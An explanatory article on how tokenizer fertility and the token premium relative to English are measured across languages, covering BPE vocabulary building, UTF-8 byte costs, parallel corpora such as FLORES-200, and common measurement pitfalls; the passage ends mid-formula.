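# Tokenizer fertility and parity: measuring how token costs differ between languages

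## Why does the same sentence take more tokens in some languages?

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before it reaches the model. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, which OpenAI's current models still use, Hindi takes 1.57 times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Santali, an Indian language with its own script, takes 13.7 times as many (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, 2026). Providers usually charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once, so Santali speakers pay more for the same content and can give the model less of it at a time.

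Researchers measure this difference in two ways. Fertility is the number of tokens per word in one language. The premium is a language's token count divided by the English token count for the same translated text, and a tokenizer is at parity when the premium is close to 1. Both measures depend on how the tokenizer gets its list of tokens.

### Tokens and vocabularies

That list is the vocabulary, and it is fixed before the model's training begins. Each token on it has a number, and the model computes with these numbers.

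No list of words is complete enough to cover all text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) lists several difficult cases: contractions like "won't", spelling mistakes, names such as Cottonshopeburnfoot, and languages such as Chinese and Burmese that put no spaces between words. A short list of single characters or bytes can spell anything, but the resulting sequences are very long. The attention layers in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, relate every token to every other, so their computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

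Most models therefore use subwords. A common word gets its own token, while a rare one is split into pieces, so Cottonshopeburnfoot becomes Cotton, shop, e, burn and foot. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) introduced the now standard way of finding these pieces to language processing. Translation systems at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, but German writers can form a new compound whenever they need one. Vocabulary size is still a compromise, because a larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens but makes the model larger.

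Vocabularies have since grown. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) lists 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, 100,277 for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o's vocabulary, split equally among 204 languages, would give each fewer than a thousand tokens, and the usual method of building a vocabulary divides tokens very unequally.

### Building a vocabulary by hand

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Sennrich and colleagues adapted from a 1994 data-compression technique, builds a tokenizer's vocabulary. It starts with single characters or, in most current tokenizers, single bytes. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token everywhere it occurs, and counts again. Each round is called a merge, and the process stops when the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose.

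A small example shows the effect on a language with little training text. Suppose the training text has eighteen words. Sixteen are English: "sun" six times, "hot" five times, "run" three times and "not" twice. The other two are Swahili, "jua" (sun) and "moto" (heat, hot), once each. The words contain ten different letters, so the vocabulary starts with ten tokens. It has room for four more.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Where it occurs | New token |
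|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + n | 9 | sun, run | un |
| 2 | o + t | 8 | hot, not, moto | ot |
| 3 | s + un | 6 | sun | sun |
| 4 | h + ot | 5 | hot | hot |

The vocabulary is now full. "Sun" and "hot" are one token each, while "jua" is split into j, u, a and "moto" into m, ot, o. The piece "ot" was merged only because those letters also appear together in English. The two English words take two tokens in total, and their Swahili counterparts take six. Enlarging the vocabulary would not help Swahili immediately, because the next two merges would complete "run" and "not" before any pair found only in Swahili was merged.

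If "jua" occurs ten times instead of once, its pairs are merged first. The first two merges build the whole word, and the remaining two produce "un" and "ot". The vocabulary is then full, so "sun" and "hot" take two tokens each. The only change is the amount of Swahili in the training text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* that standard BPE picks each merge by a single count over the entire corpus, which favours the languages that supply most of the text.

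After training, the tokenizer applies the recorded merges to new text in their original order. It can handle words that were not in the training text, such as "shot", which it splits into "s" and "hot". A less common method, the unigram tokenizer that Kudo introduced in *Subword Regularization* (2018), works in the opposite direction. It starts with a vocabulary that is far too large and, as *Between words and characters* (2021) describes it, repeatedly discards the least probable entries.

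### The cut before the merges

Tokenizers rarely run BPE on raw text. They first split the text into chunks using a fixed rule, a step called pre-tokenization, and then merge only within each chunk. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4o's rule, which separates runs of letters, runs of one to three digits, punctuation and white space. No token in GPT-4o's tokenizer can therefore span two words, so "of the" takes at least two tokens, however often the two words appear together.

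This rule works fairly well for English, because its chunks are words and most common words become single tokens. In other languages, it can split a word into chunks that merging can never rejoin. GPT-2's rule defines a word as an unbroken run of letters, but the Unicode standard does not class the vowel signs of Indian scripts as letters. Regmi and colleagues give the example of "nepālī", which has six characters in the Devanagari script, three of them vowel signs. GPT-2's rule cuts it into six chunks, so the word can never take fewer than six tokens.

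Scripts without spaces pose a different problem, because a whole sentence can form one chunk. In their own tokenizer, Arimbur and colleagues limited chunks to three characters for Chinese and Japanese and six letters for Thai, Khmer and several others.

### Unknown characters and bytes

The toy vocabulary above also lacks the letter i, because no word in the training text contains one. A tokenizer that works from characters therefore cannot encode "maji", the Swahili word for water.

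Older tokenizers replaced any text they could not build from their vocabulary with a special unknown token, so the model could not recover words written in a script that the vocabulary lacked. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, ran 400 sentences in each of eleven scripts through the tokenizer of mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google. The tokenizer's vocabulary has no characters from the script of Odia, a language of eastern India, and 87.9% of the tokens for the Odia sentences were the unknown token.

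Current tokenizers avoid this by representing text as bytes, the units in which computers store it, instead of characters. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent any text. Nearly all text on the web is in UTF-8, which encodes each character in one to four bytes. Yergeau's *UTF-8*, the internet specification for this encoding, assigns one byte to each of the old ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation) and two to four bytes to every other character.

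| Character | Script | Bytes in UTF-8 | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Latin | 61 | 1 |
| г | Cyrillic | D0 B3 | 2 |
| ل | Arabic | D9 84 | 2 |
| अ | Devanagari | E0 A4 85 | 3 |
| ሀ | Ethiopic | E1 88 80 | 3 |
| 言 | Chinese | E8 A8 80 | 3 |

Tokenizers use bytes in two ways, and *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) lists which model families use each. A byte-level tokenizer runs BPE directly on bytes. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use this type. A byte-fallback tokenizer builds its vocabulary from whole characters and uses single bytes only for characters missing from that vocabulary. Llama 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use this type. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) notes that most popular large models include byte tokens in some form.

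Byte-level BPE can encode any script, but some scripts take more tokens than others. An unaccented Latin letter is one token before training starts, while a Devanagari letter is three and needs two merges to become one, before any merge can start building syllables or words. If the training text has little Devanagari, even those first merges may not happen. Firestone and colleagues show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits the nine characters of अग्निमीळे, the opening word of the *Rigveda*, into twelve tokens. The first letter alone becomes two tokens, E0 A4 and 85, and neither is a character by itself. In their example of a Serbian phrase in Cyrillic, Qwen3's tokenizer keeps every letter whole.

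Byte fallback can leave a script in an even worse state. Pramod also tested TinyLlama, a small open model that uses Llama 2's tokenizer, and found that 93.6% of its tokens for Odia were raw bytes. The rest were mostly spaces, digits and punctuation. This is better than mBERT's blanks, since the bytes preserve the text and a model could in principle learn to read them. But nearly every character takes three tokens, and the usual check for unknown tokens misses the problem because a tokenizer that can always fall back on bytes never produces them.

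### Why the comparison needs translated text

Differences also appear between languages that share an alphabet. Petrov and colleagues gave a small example in 2023, using the tokenizer that GPT-4 had at the time. "Have a great day!" took five tokens, one for each word and one for the exclamation mark. The Portuguese "Tenha um ótimo dia!" took eight, and the Italian "Vi auguro una buona giornata!" took nine:

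- English: Have · a · great · day · !
- Portuguese: Ten · ha · um · ó · t · imo · dia · !
- Italian: Vi · aug · uro · una · bu · ona · giorn · ata · !

The Portuguese sentence has as many words as the English one, so its three extra tokens all come from words that the tokenizer split. The Italian has four extra tokens, three from split words and one because Italian uses five words where English uses four. The token from the extra word is included in a count over the whole translated sentence, but a count of tokens per word would miss it.

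The gap was far wider for a more distant script. One of the words for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, consists of a consonant and three marks. The same tokenizer split it into nine tokens, compared with one for the English word.

A single sentence can illustrate how token counts differ between languages, but measuring the difference fairly takes a good deal of text with the same content in every language. Comparing a Hindi newspaper with an English novel would mix the tokenizer's behaviour with differences in subject and style. Foroutan and colleagues point out that dividing by the length of each text does not solve this, because the unit of length adds its own bias. Many languages do not clearly separate words in writing, and the number of bytes per character depends on the script. A parallel corpus, which is a set of texts in translation, keeps the content constant.

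The standard corpus for comparing token counts between languages is FLORES-200. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced it and describes it as 3,001 sentences taken from three of Wikipedia's English-language sister sites, which are a news site, a travel guide and a library of children's books. The sentences average about 21 words, and professional translators put them into 204 languages, a few of which appear in two scripts. Of these sentences, 2,009 are public, in sets of 997 and 1,012, and the rest were held back for testing. Most recent research comparing token counts between languages uses one or both of the public sets. The Open Language Data Initiative, a community project, now maintains and extends the corpus as FLORES+.

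The translations are less uniform than the project intended. Independent reviewers were supposed to score every language at 90% or better. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had a native speaker recheck the first 50 sentences in each of four languages. The original scoring formula was never published, so they used their own version, and all four languages fell short, from 76% for Japanese down to 40% for Jinghpaw, another language of Myanmar. For token counts, the type of error matters more than the score. The Jinghpaw reviewer marked missing information 20 times in the 50 sentences, and omissions lower a translation's token count, so the language appears to need fewer tokens than it does.

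Even careful translators produce texts of different lengths. In *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026) report that their text in Xichangana, a Mozambican variety that shares a language code with South African Tsonga, is about a fifth shorter than the Tsonga text of the same sentences. Spelling conventions, word choice and the translators' habits may all contribute. A gap of 10 or 20% between two languages on FLORES may therefore come as much from the translations as from the tokenizer, but thirteenfold gaps like Santali's are far outside that range.

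To find out whether extra tokens go together with worse answers, researchers also need a task they can score on the same sentences. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a topic classification task built from FLORES-200. Four annotators assigned topics to the English sentences, and the final set keeps 1,004 of them under seven topics such as health, sports and travel. Since a translation has the same topic as its original, the labels carry over to the other languages. The dataset covers 205 languages, including N'Ko, a West African language added later. The annotators agreed only moderately, and Adelani and colleagues dropped the category "nature" because it overlapped too much with science and geography, so some of models' mistakes on SIB-200 will reflect doubtful labels. The same doubtful labels apply in every language, however, so a difference in accuracy between two languages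 must have another cause.

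## What does fertility measure, and when does it mislead?

The formula for fertility is a simple division:

F = tokens / words

At a fertility of 1, every word is a single token. At 1.2, a hundred words take 120 tokens, for instance because 80 stay whole and 20 split in two. At 3, a hundred words take 300 tokens, an average of three per word.

English has a fertility near the low end with current tokenizers. In *Beyond Fertility*, Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025) measured English fertility for six tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and got values between 1.22 and 1.27. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, cites values of about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese from Ovcharov's *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026). Whether Greek needs two and a half times as many tokens as English to say the same thing depends on how many words it uses,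 which fertility doesn't measure.

### From treebanks to model reports

Fertility came to language models through a blog post, *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (Ács, 2019), which took the term from statistical machine translation, where it meant the number of words that one word of the original is translated into. Ács ran mBERT's tokenizer on treebanks (collections of sentences that linguists have divided into words and annotated) in 54 languages. The tokenizer split the Hungarian word "elvégezhetitek" (roughly "you can carry it out") into six pieces, giving it a fertility of 6. Averages over whole treebanks were much lower, from 1.16 for Galician to 2.85 for Telugu.

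Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, used the same measure to compare mBERT's tokenizer with tokenizers built for a single language, in nine languages. They paired it with the proportion of continued words, which is the share of words that the tokenizer splits at all. The two can diverge. Take ten words that become fifteen tokens, a fertility of 1.5. The tokenizer may have cut five of the words in two, or it may have left nine whole and broken the tenth into six pieces. The proportion of continued words is 50% in one case and 10% in the other. Something like this happened with Indonesian, where mBERT's fertility was close to that of the Indonesian tokenizer but it split more than twice as large a share of the words. (Ács also published a "continuation" figure, but it is a share of all word pieces, so it does not match the later measure.)

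In most comparisons the two measures rise and fall together. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) reports both for the tokenizer of a Nordic-language model and finds very similar patterns. Many later reports give only fertility. In *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*, Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) present a model for the 24 official languages of the European Union and compare fertility on 2,000 FLORES-200 sentences to support their choice of a custom tokenizer. Its fertility was similar to or lower than that of the alternatives in 19 of the 24 languages, and the advantage was clearest in languages with long words, such as Finnish, German and Hungarian.

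### Choices that change the number

Fertility depends on what counts as a word, which the formula does not define. GPT-4's original tokenizer splits "Have a great day!" into five tokens. If words are separated by spaces, the sentence has four words and a fertility of 1.25. Treebanks treat punctuation marks as separate units, which gives the sentence five units and a fertility of 1. Counting this way lowers the fertility of the Portuguese version, which has eight tokens, from 2.0 to 1.6.

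Somide instead applies UAX-29, the Unicode standard's rules for locating word boundaries, to every language. These rules separate "day" from the exclamation mark, but the person counting must still decide whether the mark is a word. Somide warns that the rules work poorly for Ethiopic script and for languages such as Kinyarwanda and isiXhosa, which build long words out of many parts. Expert segmentation is also inconsistent between languages. Ács points out that Japanese and Korean build words in similar ways, but the Japanese treebanks split off inflections as separate words while the Korean ones do not. The extra words make Japanese fertility look lower.

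Fertility also depends on whether the tokenizer receives running text or one word at a time. For Llama 3.1's tokenizer, Nayeem and colleagues give an English fertility of 1.23 on news text, while Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, gives 1.55 on Wikipedia articles. The gap probably arises because Chiu's formula passes each word to the tokenizer separately. Tokenizers of this type store many words together with the space in front of them, so a word without its space can break into more pieces. The difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Chiu's other measurements support this explanation. The same tokenizer averages 5.14 characters per token on the English articles, and an English word with its space is about six characters long, so running text should take about 1.2 tokens per word.

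Some accented letters have two encodings in Unicode. The letter é can be one character of two bytes, or a plain e followed by a separate accent, which makes two characters and three bytes. A tokenizer may treat the two forms differently even though they look identical. Somide converts all text to the composed form (called NFC) before counting anything, which matters for languages like Yoruba that mark tone with accents.

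Many tokenizers also add special tokens, such as a marker for the start of a text. One extra token raises fertility by 0.25 in a four-word sentence but by only 0.05 in a 21-word sentence, so Somide and Chiu both leave these tokens out. Researchers who get their counts from a provider's online service may not be able to exclude them. Ovcharov measured the fertility of Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer on the same Ukrainian text and got 2.197 from the online service and 2.158 from a local copy. Hidden markers could explain the difference of about one token for every 26 words, which is small enough to ignore in most comparisons.

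The last choice is how to combine sentences. Suppose a test set has only two:

| | Words | Tokens | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | 2 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Long sentence | 18 | 24 | 1.33 |
| Totals, then division | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| Average of the two ratios | | | 2.17 |

Averaging the ratios gives the two-word sentence as much influence as the eighteen-word one. Dividing the totals gives every word equal weight, and the result matches what a user pays for the whole text. Somide divides totals. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a software package for evaluating tokenizers, averages ratios for fertility. For compression rate, which is nearly the inverse of fertility, it divides totals to avoid a bias toward short texts. The two methods agree when all sentences have the same number of words, so the choice matters most for collections that mix headlines or chat messages with long prose.

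### Words hold different amounts of meaning

Researchers could settle all of these choices by agreeing on a convention. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) decline to use fertility to compare languages for a more basic reason, which is that linguists have no widely accepted definition of a word that holds across languages. Spaces are a poor guide to word boundaries even in English, where "ice cream" contains a space but behaves like a single word.

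Even with a shared definition of a word, languages would still pack different amounts of meaning into each one. *Languages Through the Looking Glass of BPE Compression* (Gutierrez-Vasques, Bentz and Samardžić, 2023) gives an example, which Arnett and colleagues cite. "They wanted to catch a walrus" has six words and 29 characters in English. In an Inuit language, probably Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, it is one word of 13 characters, "aaffakkumasut". Suppose a tokenizer splits each version into six tokens. Fertility is then 1 for the English sentence and 6 for the Inuit one, even though both use the same number of tokens.

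The same distortion occurs on a smaller scale between closely related languages. In the greeting from the previous section, Italian has a lower fertility than Portuguese (1.8 versus 2.0) but takes one more token.

The same fertility value can also reflect different tokenizer behavior depending on the language. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) contrasts Chinese, which has close to one morpheme (the smallest unit of meaning) per word, with Malayalam, which adds several morphemes to a word in sequence. A tokenizer with a fertility of 3 in Malayalam may be splitting words exactly at morpheme boundaries, while the same value in English would mean that it breaks up ordinary words.

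### Why Japanese seems to need 56 times as many tokens

Chiu evaluated 24 tokenizers in 15 languages and reports that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English (91.1 against 1.63). Petrov and colleagues tested the same tokenizer on translated sentences and found that Japanese took 3.00 times as many tokens as English. More than half of all kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese, take three GPT-2 tokens each, so a threefold difference is believable but a 56-fold difference is not.

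The explanation is in how Chiu counted words. A word in *TokLens* is any stretch of text between two spaces, and Japanese does not put spaces between words. Chiu also reports characters per token, and with those figures it is possible to work out how long a Japanese "word" was and what the same content would take in English:

1. GPT-2's tokenizer averages about 0.7 Japanese characters per token, so 91.1 tokens cover about 64 characters. That is a sentence or a long clause.
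2. According to Petrov and colleagues, Japanese needs only 0.44 times as many characters as English for the same content. The English equivalent of 64 Japanese characters is therefore about 145 characters, or some two dozen words.
3. English averages 5.05 characters per token with this tokenizer, so those 145 characters take about 29 tokens.
4. Dividing 91 by 29 gives about 3.1.

The two studies' results for the tokenizer therefore agree closely, even though one study used Wikipedia articles and the other used translated sentences. The figure of 56 comes from comparing a whole Japanese sentence with a single English word.

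Chiu acknowledges in the paper's limitations that spaces don't reliably separate words in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The abstract gives the figure of 56 without this warning and reports that newer tokenizers such as Gemma-2's cut the gap to under 4. That lower figure matches Chiu's comparison of tokens per character, so most of the improvement comes from a change of measure. Gemma-2's tokenizer still uses 37.0 tokens per space-separated word in Japanese and 1.42 in English, a ratio of 26.

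Others have tried to repair fertility for such scripts by changing the unit. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, a comparison of seven tokenizers in 100 languages, counts each character as a unit in Chinese, Japanese, Thai and several other scripts, and each syllable in Tibetan. Fertility can then fall below 1, because one token often covers several characters. Gemma 3's tokenizer scores 0.37 in Thai. Published values for Chinese differ more than tenfold depending on the unit:

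| Source | Tokenizer | Unit | Tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubler | Kimi K2 | Character | 0.67 |
| Nayeem and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Word | 1.95 |
| Chiu | DeepSeek-V3 | Text between spaces | 10.9 |

The last two rows describe the same tokenizer. None of these numbers can be meaningfully compared with an English fertility of 1.2, and Gubler calls such values incommensurable across languages.

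### Alternatives to counting words

Two common measures avoid words altogether:

characters per token = characters / tokens

bytes per token = UTF-8 bytes / tokens

Higher values of characters per token and bytes per token mean that each token covers more text. Neither measure requires splitting text into words, and Somide reports both beside fertility for every language so that no conclusion rests on word counts alone. But characters and bytes also carry different amounts of meaning in different languages. Suppose a tokenizer uses the same number of tokens for the English and Japanese versions of a text. The Japanese version has 0.44 times as many characters, so if the tokenizer averages 5 characters per token in English, it averages only 2.2 in Japanese. A reader who relied on this measure alone would wrongly conclude that the tokenizer handles Japanese badly.

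Bytes per token has the opposite bias for many scripts. Chiu considers it the fairer of the two because it takes account of characters that need several bytes. Arnett and colleagues reject it for comparisons between languages because the number of bytes needed for the same content also varies. Petrov and colleagues found that the Shan translation of a text has 3.94 times as many bytes as the English one, so a tokenizer that used the same number of tokens for both would score almost four times as high in Shan. Gubler reports 9.3 bytes per token for Gemma 3's tokenizer in Hindi, which is only a little over three Devanagari characters. This score still makes Hindi look far more efficient than English, for which Chiu reports values between 4.3 and 5.2 across all the tokenizers tested.

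Nayeem and colleagues keep words but stop averaging their pieces. Their single-token retention rate is the percentage of words that the tokenizer leaves whole:

retention rate = 100 × (words encoded as one token) / (all words tested)

On the same words, this measure equals 100% minus the proportion of continued words that Rust and colleagues used. Nayeem and colleagues' new step is to test a list of 1,000 common words and their translations instead of running text, so a frequent word such as "the" counts only once and Chinese sentences don't have to be divided into words. They argue that fertility gives very different tokenizers similar scores and does not show which words lack a token of their own. On news and informal text, the fertility of their six tokenizers ranged from 1.37 to 1.68 in French, 1.32 to 1.61 in Spanish and 1.82 to 2.40 in Chinese.

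They calculated retention for English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. All six tokenizers kept the great majority of English words whole. Retention was also high for Chinese, and highest with the tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, both from Chinese developers, even though Chinese had the highest fertility of the four languages whose fertility they measured. Hindi had the lowest retention with every tokenizer. Chiu calculated retention on running text instead and found a similar gap between English and Hindi, at 64% versus 4% for Qwen2.5's tokenizer and 73% versus 28% for Gemma-2's.

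A developer can act on the result by adding the missing common words to the vocabulary. As a measure of how many tokens a text needs, however, the rate is cruder than fertility, because a word split into two pieces counts the same as a word split into nine. A list of translated dictionary words may also understate how often a tokenizer splits words in languages with many inflected forms, if the basic form has a token but the forms common in real sentences do not. On running text, the rate, like fertility, depends on how words are defined. In Chiu's figures, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps 15% of Japanese "words" whole, compared with 3% for Hindi. Since the Japanese "words" average 91 tokens, the whole ones are probably numbers, punctuation marks and scraps of Latin text that stand between spaces.

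### Comparing tokenizers on one language

Most of these problems disappear when the language stays the same. If tokenizers A and B process the same text, the word count cancels out:

F(A) / F(B) = (tokens from A / words) / (tokens from B / words) = tokens from A / tokens from B

The ratio of two tokenizers' fertilities on the same text is correct under any definition of a word, provided that both calculations use the same definition and divide total tokens by total words. For Thai, Chiu reports a fertility of 53.9 for GPT-2's tokenizer and 10.9 for Gemma-2's. These figures are a poor measure of tokens per Thai word, since Thai uses spaces to separate phrases, but their ratio shows that the newer tokenizer needs about a fifth as many tokens for the same articles.

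Tokenizers also have to be compared on the same text. Nayeem and colleagues measured a French fertility of 1.67 on news and 1.58 on informal writing for Llama 3.1's tokenizer. That difference is large enough to reverse a close ranking if each tokenizer is tested on its own test set.

Used this way, fertility helps with practical questions about tokenizer design. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023) varied the vocabulary size of English-only tokenizers and found that their fertility on English text changed little, which suggests that a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens may be enough for an English-only tokenizer. The GPT-SW3 report compared its multilingual tokenizer with single-language ones and found that each human language tested had the lowest fertility with its own tokenizer, though program code did not. Specialists still use fertility to choose among existing tokenizers. For example,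 *LAMB* (2026) compares twelve on Latin and finds that mBERT's has the highest fertility of the multilingual ones.

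## How is parity with English calculated?

The premium leaves words out of the comparison. Petrov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, define it for a sentence and its translation in any two languages:

premium of language A relative to language B = tokens in A / tokens in B

Parity requires a ratio close to 1, but the definition sets no cutoff for "close". *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* applies the definition to a whole corpus at once, which gives one figure per language. Papers often report premiums as "parity", so a "parity of 1.6" usually means a premium of 1.6.

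### From a corpus to a premium

A careful measurement takes six steps:

1. Choose a parallel corpus and check that the versions match.
2. Convert every version to the same Unicode form.
3. Count the tokens in each version, leaving out special tokens.
4. Check that the tokens still contain the whole text.
5. Add up the tokens for each language and divide by the English total.
6. Estimate how much the result depends on the particular sentences in the corpus.

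FLORES-200 is the usual corpus, but some studies use others. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) uses NTREX-128, which consists of 1,997 English news sentences from 123 documents and 128 professional translations of them. For regional languages of France that NTREX-128 lacks, it uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a text of about 1,750 English words that exists in some 390 languages. To check for missing passages, Serval compared the paragraph structure of 20 versions with the English and found a match of at least 95% in all but Wolof, which reached 85%. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) also uses the Declaration, but only the 27 articles present in all 31 languages it studies.

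Skipping the second step can distort a result badly. For GPT-4's original tokenizer, Câmara reports a Vietnamese premium of 4.45, while Petrov and colleagues got 2.45 on FLORES-200. The likely cause is that the Declaration's Vietnamese file stores accents as separate characters. Five of the tokenizers Câmara tested give Vietnamese a premium between 3.56 and 4.45, but Qwen 2.5's, which joins accents to their letters before splitting the text, gives 1.47. Câmara lists Vietnamese among the languages that GPT-4o's tokenizer still handles poorly, but that result probably reflects how the file stores accents more than the language itself.

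Special tokens are harder to leave out for current Claude models, because Anthropic does not publish their tokenizer. Serval instead sent each sentence to the company's token-counting service, which adds a fixed number of tokens to every message. To find that number, Serval sent messages containing one, two and three copies of the same text. The second copy adds only the text's own tokens, so subtracting those from the count for one copy leaves the overhead, which was 7 tokens. Including the overhead would have pulled the premium towards 1, because it adds the same amount to both languages. Claude's French premium on the news sentences would have been about 1.39 instead of 1.45.

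Researchers differ on the fifth step, as they do with fertility. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) calculates a ratio for each sentence and averages the ratios, while Serval and Câmara divide totals. Averaging can produce a contradiction. Suppose one sentence takes 10 tokens in language A and 5 in language B, and another takes 5 in A and 10 in B. The average ratio is 1.25 whichever language is the reference, so each language appears to take 25% more tokens than the other. Both totals are 15, so dividing them gives a premium of 1 in both directions.

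The last step is to calculate a confidence interval, for which most studies use a bootstrap. A program draws sentences at random from the corpus, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. It then recalculates the premium and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Each sentence has to stay with its translation, so the bootstrap is called "paired", as in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), a study of Nepali. Serval drew whole documents instead of sentences and got intervals about 1.6 times wider, presumably because sentences from one article share names and vocabulary. The intervals were still narrow, for example 1.44 to 1.47 for Claude's French premium. They measure only variation within the corpus, not how much the premium would change on another kind of text.

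### How the premium relates to fertility

A text's token count equals its fertility times its number of words. Substituting this into the premium gives:

premium = (fertility in the language × words in the language) / (fertility in English × words in English)

premium = fertility ratio × (words in the language / words in English)

The fertility ratio here is the language's fertility divided by English fertility. It equals the premium only when both versions have the same number of words. The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) published a sentence in September 2026 that shows both cases:

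| | Tokens | Words | Fertility | Fertility ratio | Words relative to English | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 11 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malayalam | 26 | 8 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 0.73 | 2.00 |
| Amharic | 78 | 11 | 7.09 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The Amharic version has as many words as the English one, so its two ratios are equal. The Malayalam version has only eight long words, so it takes 2.75 times as many tokens per word as the English but only twice as many for the whole sentence.

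Somide calls the fertility ratio a premium and interprets it as how many times more tokens speakers need to express the same meaning. *The African Language Tax* estimates costs for a workload of 1,000 English words by multiplying each language's fertility by 1,000, as if every translation also had 1,000 words. Somide acknowledges that translations vary in length but argues that using parallel text solves the problem. Parallel text keeps the content the same, but fertility is divided by each language's own word count, so the ratio still depends on how many words each translation uses.

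Languages with fewer, longer words come out looking more expensive than they are, and languages with more, shorter words look cheaper. Câmara's premiums for GPT-4o's tokenizer give a rough idea of the size of the error:

| Language | Fertility ratio (Somide, FLORES) | Premium (Câmara, Declaration) | Premium / fertility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 | 0.78 |
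| Wolof | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| French | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.12 |

The last column would be the number of words relative to English if the two texts were equivalent, but they differ, so part of each gap may come from the Declaration's legal language. French allows a better comparison because its premium and fertility ratio are both available for GPT-4's original tokenizer on FLORES. Petrov and colleagues report a premium of 1.60 and Somide reports a fertility ratio of 1.39, which implies that the French version has about 15% more words than the English.

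Zulu is much more expensive than Wolof by fertility ratio, but slightly cheaper by premium. Somide estimates that a chat assistant costs 2.26 times as much to run in Zulu as in English, but at the Declaration's premium it would cost 1.62 times as much. Somide concedes that word counts inflate the fertility of languages like Zulu, but points out that characters and bytes per token rank the scripts in the same order. The matching order supports the very large gaps, such as that of Amharic, which is far from parity on both measures, with a fertility ratio of 7.36 and a premium of 6.76 on the Declaration. It doesn't support the ranking of languages that share the Latin alphabet.

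### Tokens that stand for missing text

A single unknown token can replace a whole word or clause that the tokenizer can't encode. This lowers the token count and therefore the premium, so a language the tokenizer can't represent can appear to be encoded efficiently.

Petrov and colleagues guard against this by reporting a premium only where no more than 10% of the characters become unknown tokens. With the tokenizer of FlanT5, an English-centred model from Google, 42% of the languages exceed that limit. Premiums for the other languages in their main comparison range from 1.37 to 3.41, while GPT-4's original tokenizer reaches 15.05 for Shan. Ignoring the excluded languages, which include Chinese, Japanese and Shan, would make FlanT5's tokenizer look fairer than GPT-4's.

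Câmara calls the problem "unknown-token collapse" and applies a similar correction. The tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, replaces up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with unknown tokens. Câmara prints "n/a" for the affected languages instead of a misleadingly low number.

Some published premiums look like uncorrected cases of collapse. Churchill and Skiena report that T5's tokenizer encodes Chinese five times as efficiently as English, and that mBERT's encodes Shan more than twice as efficiently. They suggest that T5's vocabulary must have started out with many Chinese characters. Collapse is a better explanation, because Chinese failed Petrov and colleagues' test on FlanT5, which uses the same tokenizer. Even the tokenizer of RoCBert, a model built for Chinese, uses 0.38 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, nearly twice T5's apparent ratio of 0.2.

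Counting unknown tokens misses some losses. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) points out that a tokenizer may drop the characters it cannot represent, which makes its rate of unknown tokens misleadingly low. A round-trip test catches these losses by turning the tokens back into text and comparing the result with the original. Regmi and colleagues measured the share of characters lost in this test and marked the tokenizers that lose text as not comparable with the rest. The comparison has to allow for harmless changes, such as a letter and a separate accent coming back as a single character.

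Software can also fail without warning. In Somide's first run, an incomplete download of Qwen 3's tokenizer loaded without an error message and returned zero tokens for every text in every language. Somide replaced the data and promised to add an automatic check for zero counts.

### Longer translations and different texts

The premium also includes differences that do not come from the tokenizer. Serval separates one of them by splitting the premium into two factors:

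premium = (characters in the language / characters in English) × (tokens per character in the language / tokens per character in English)

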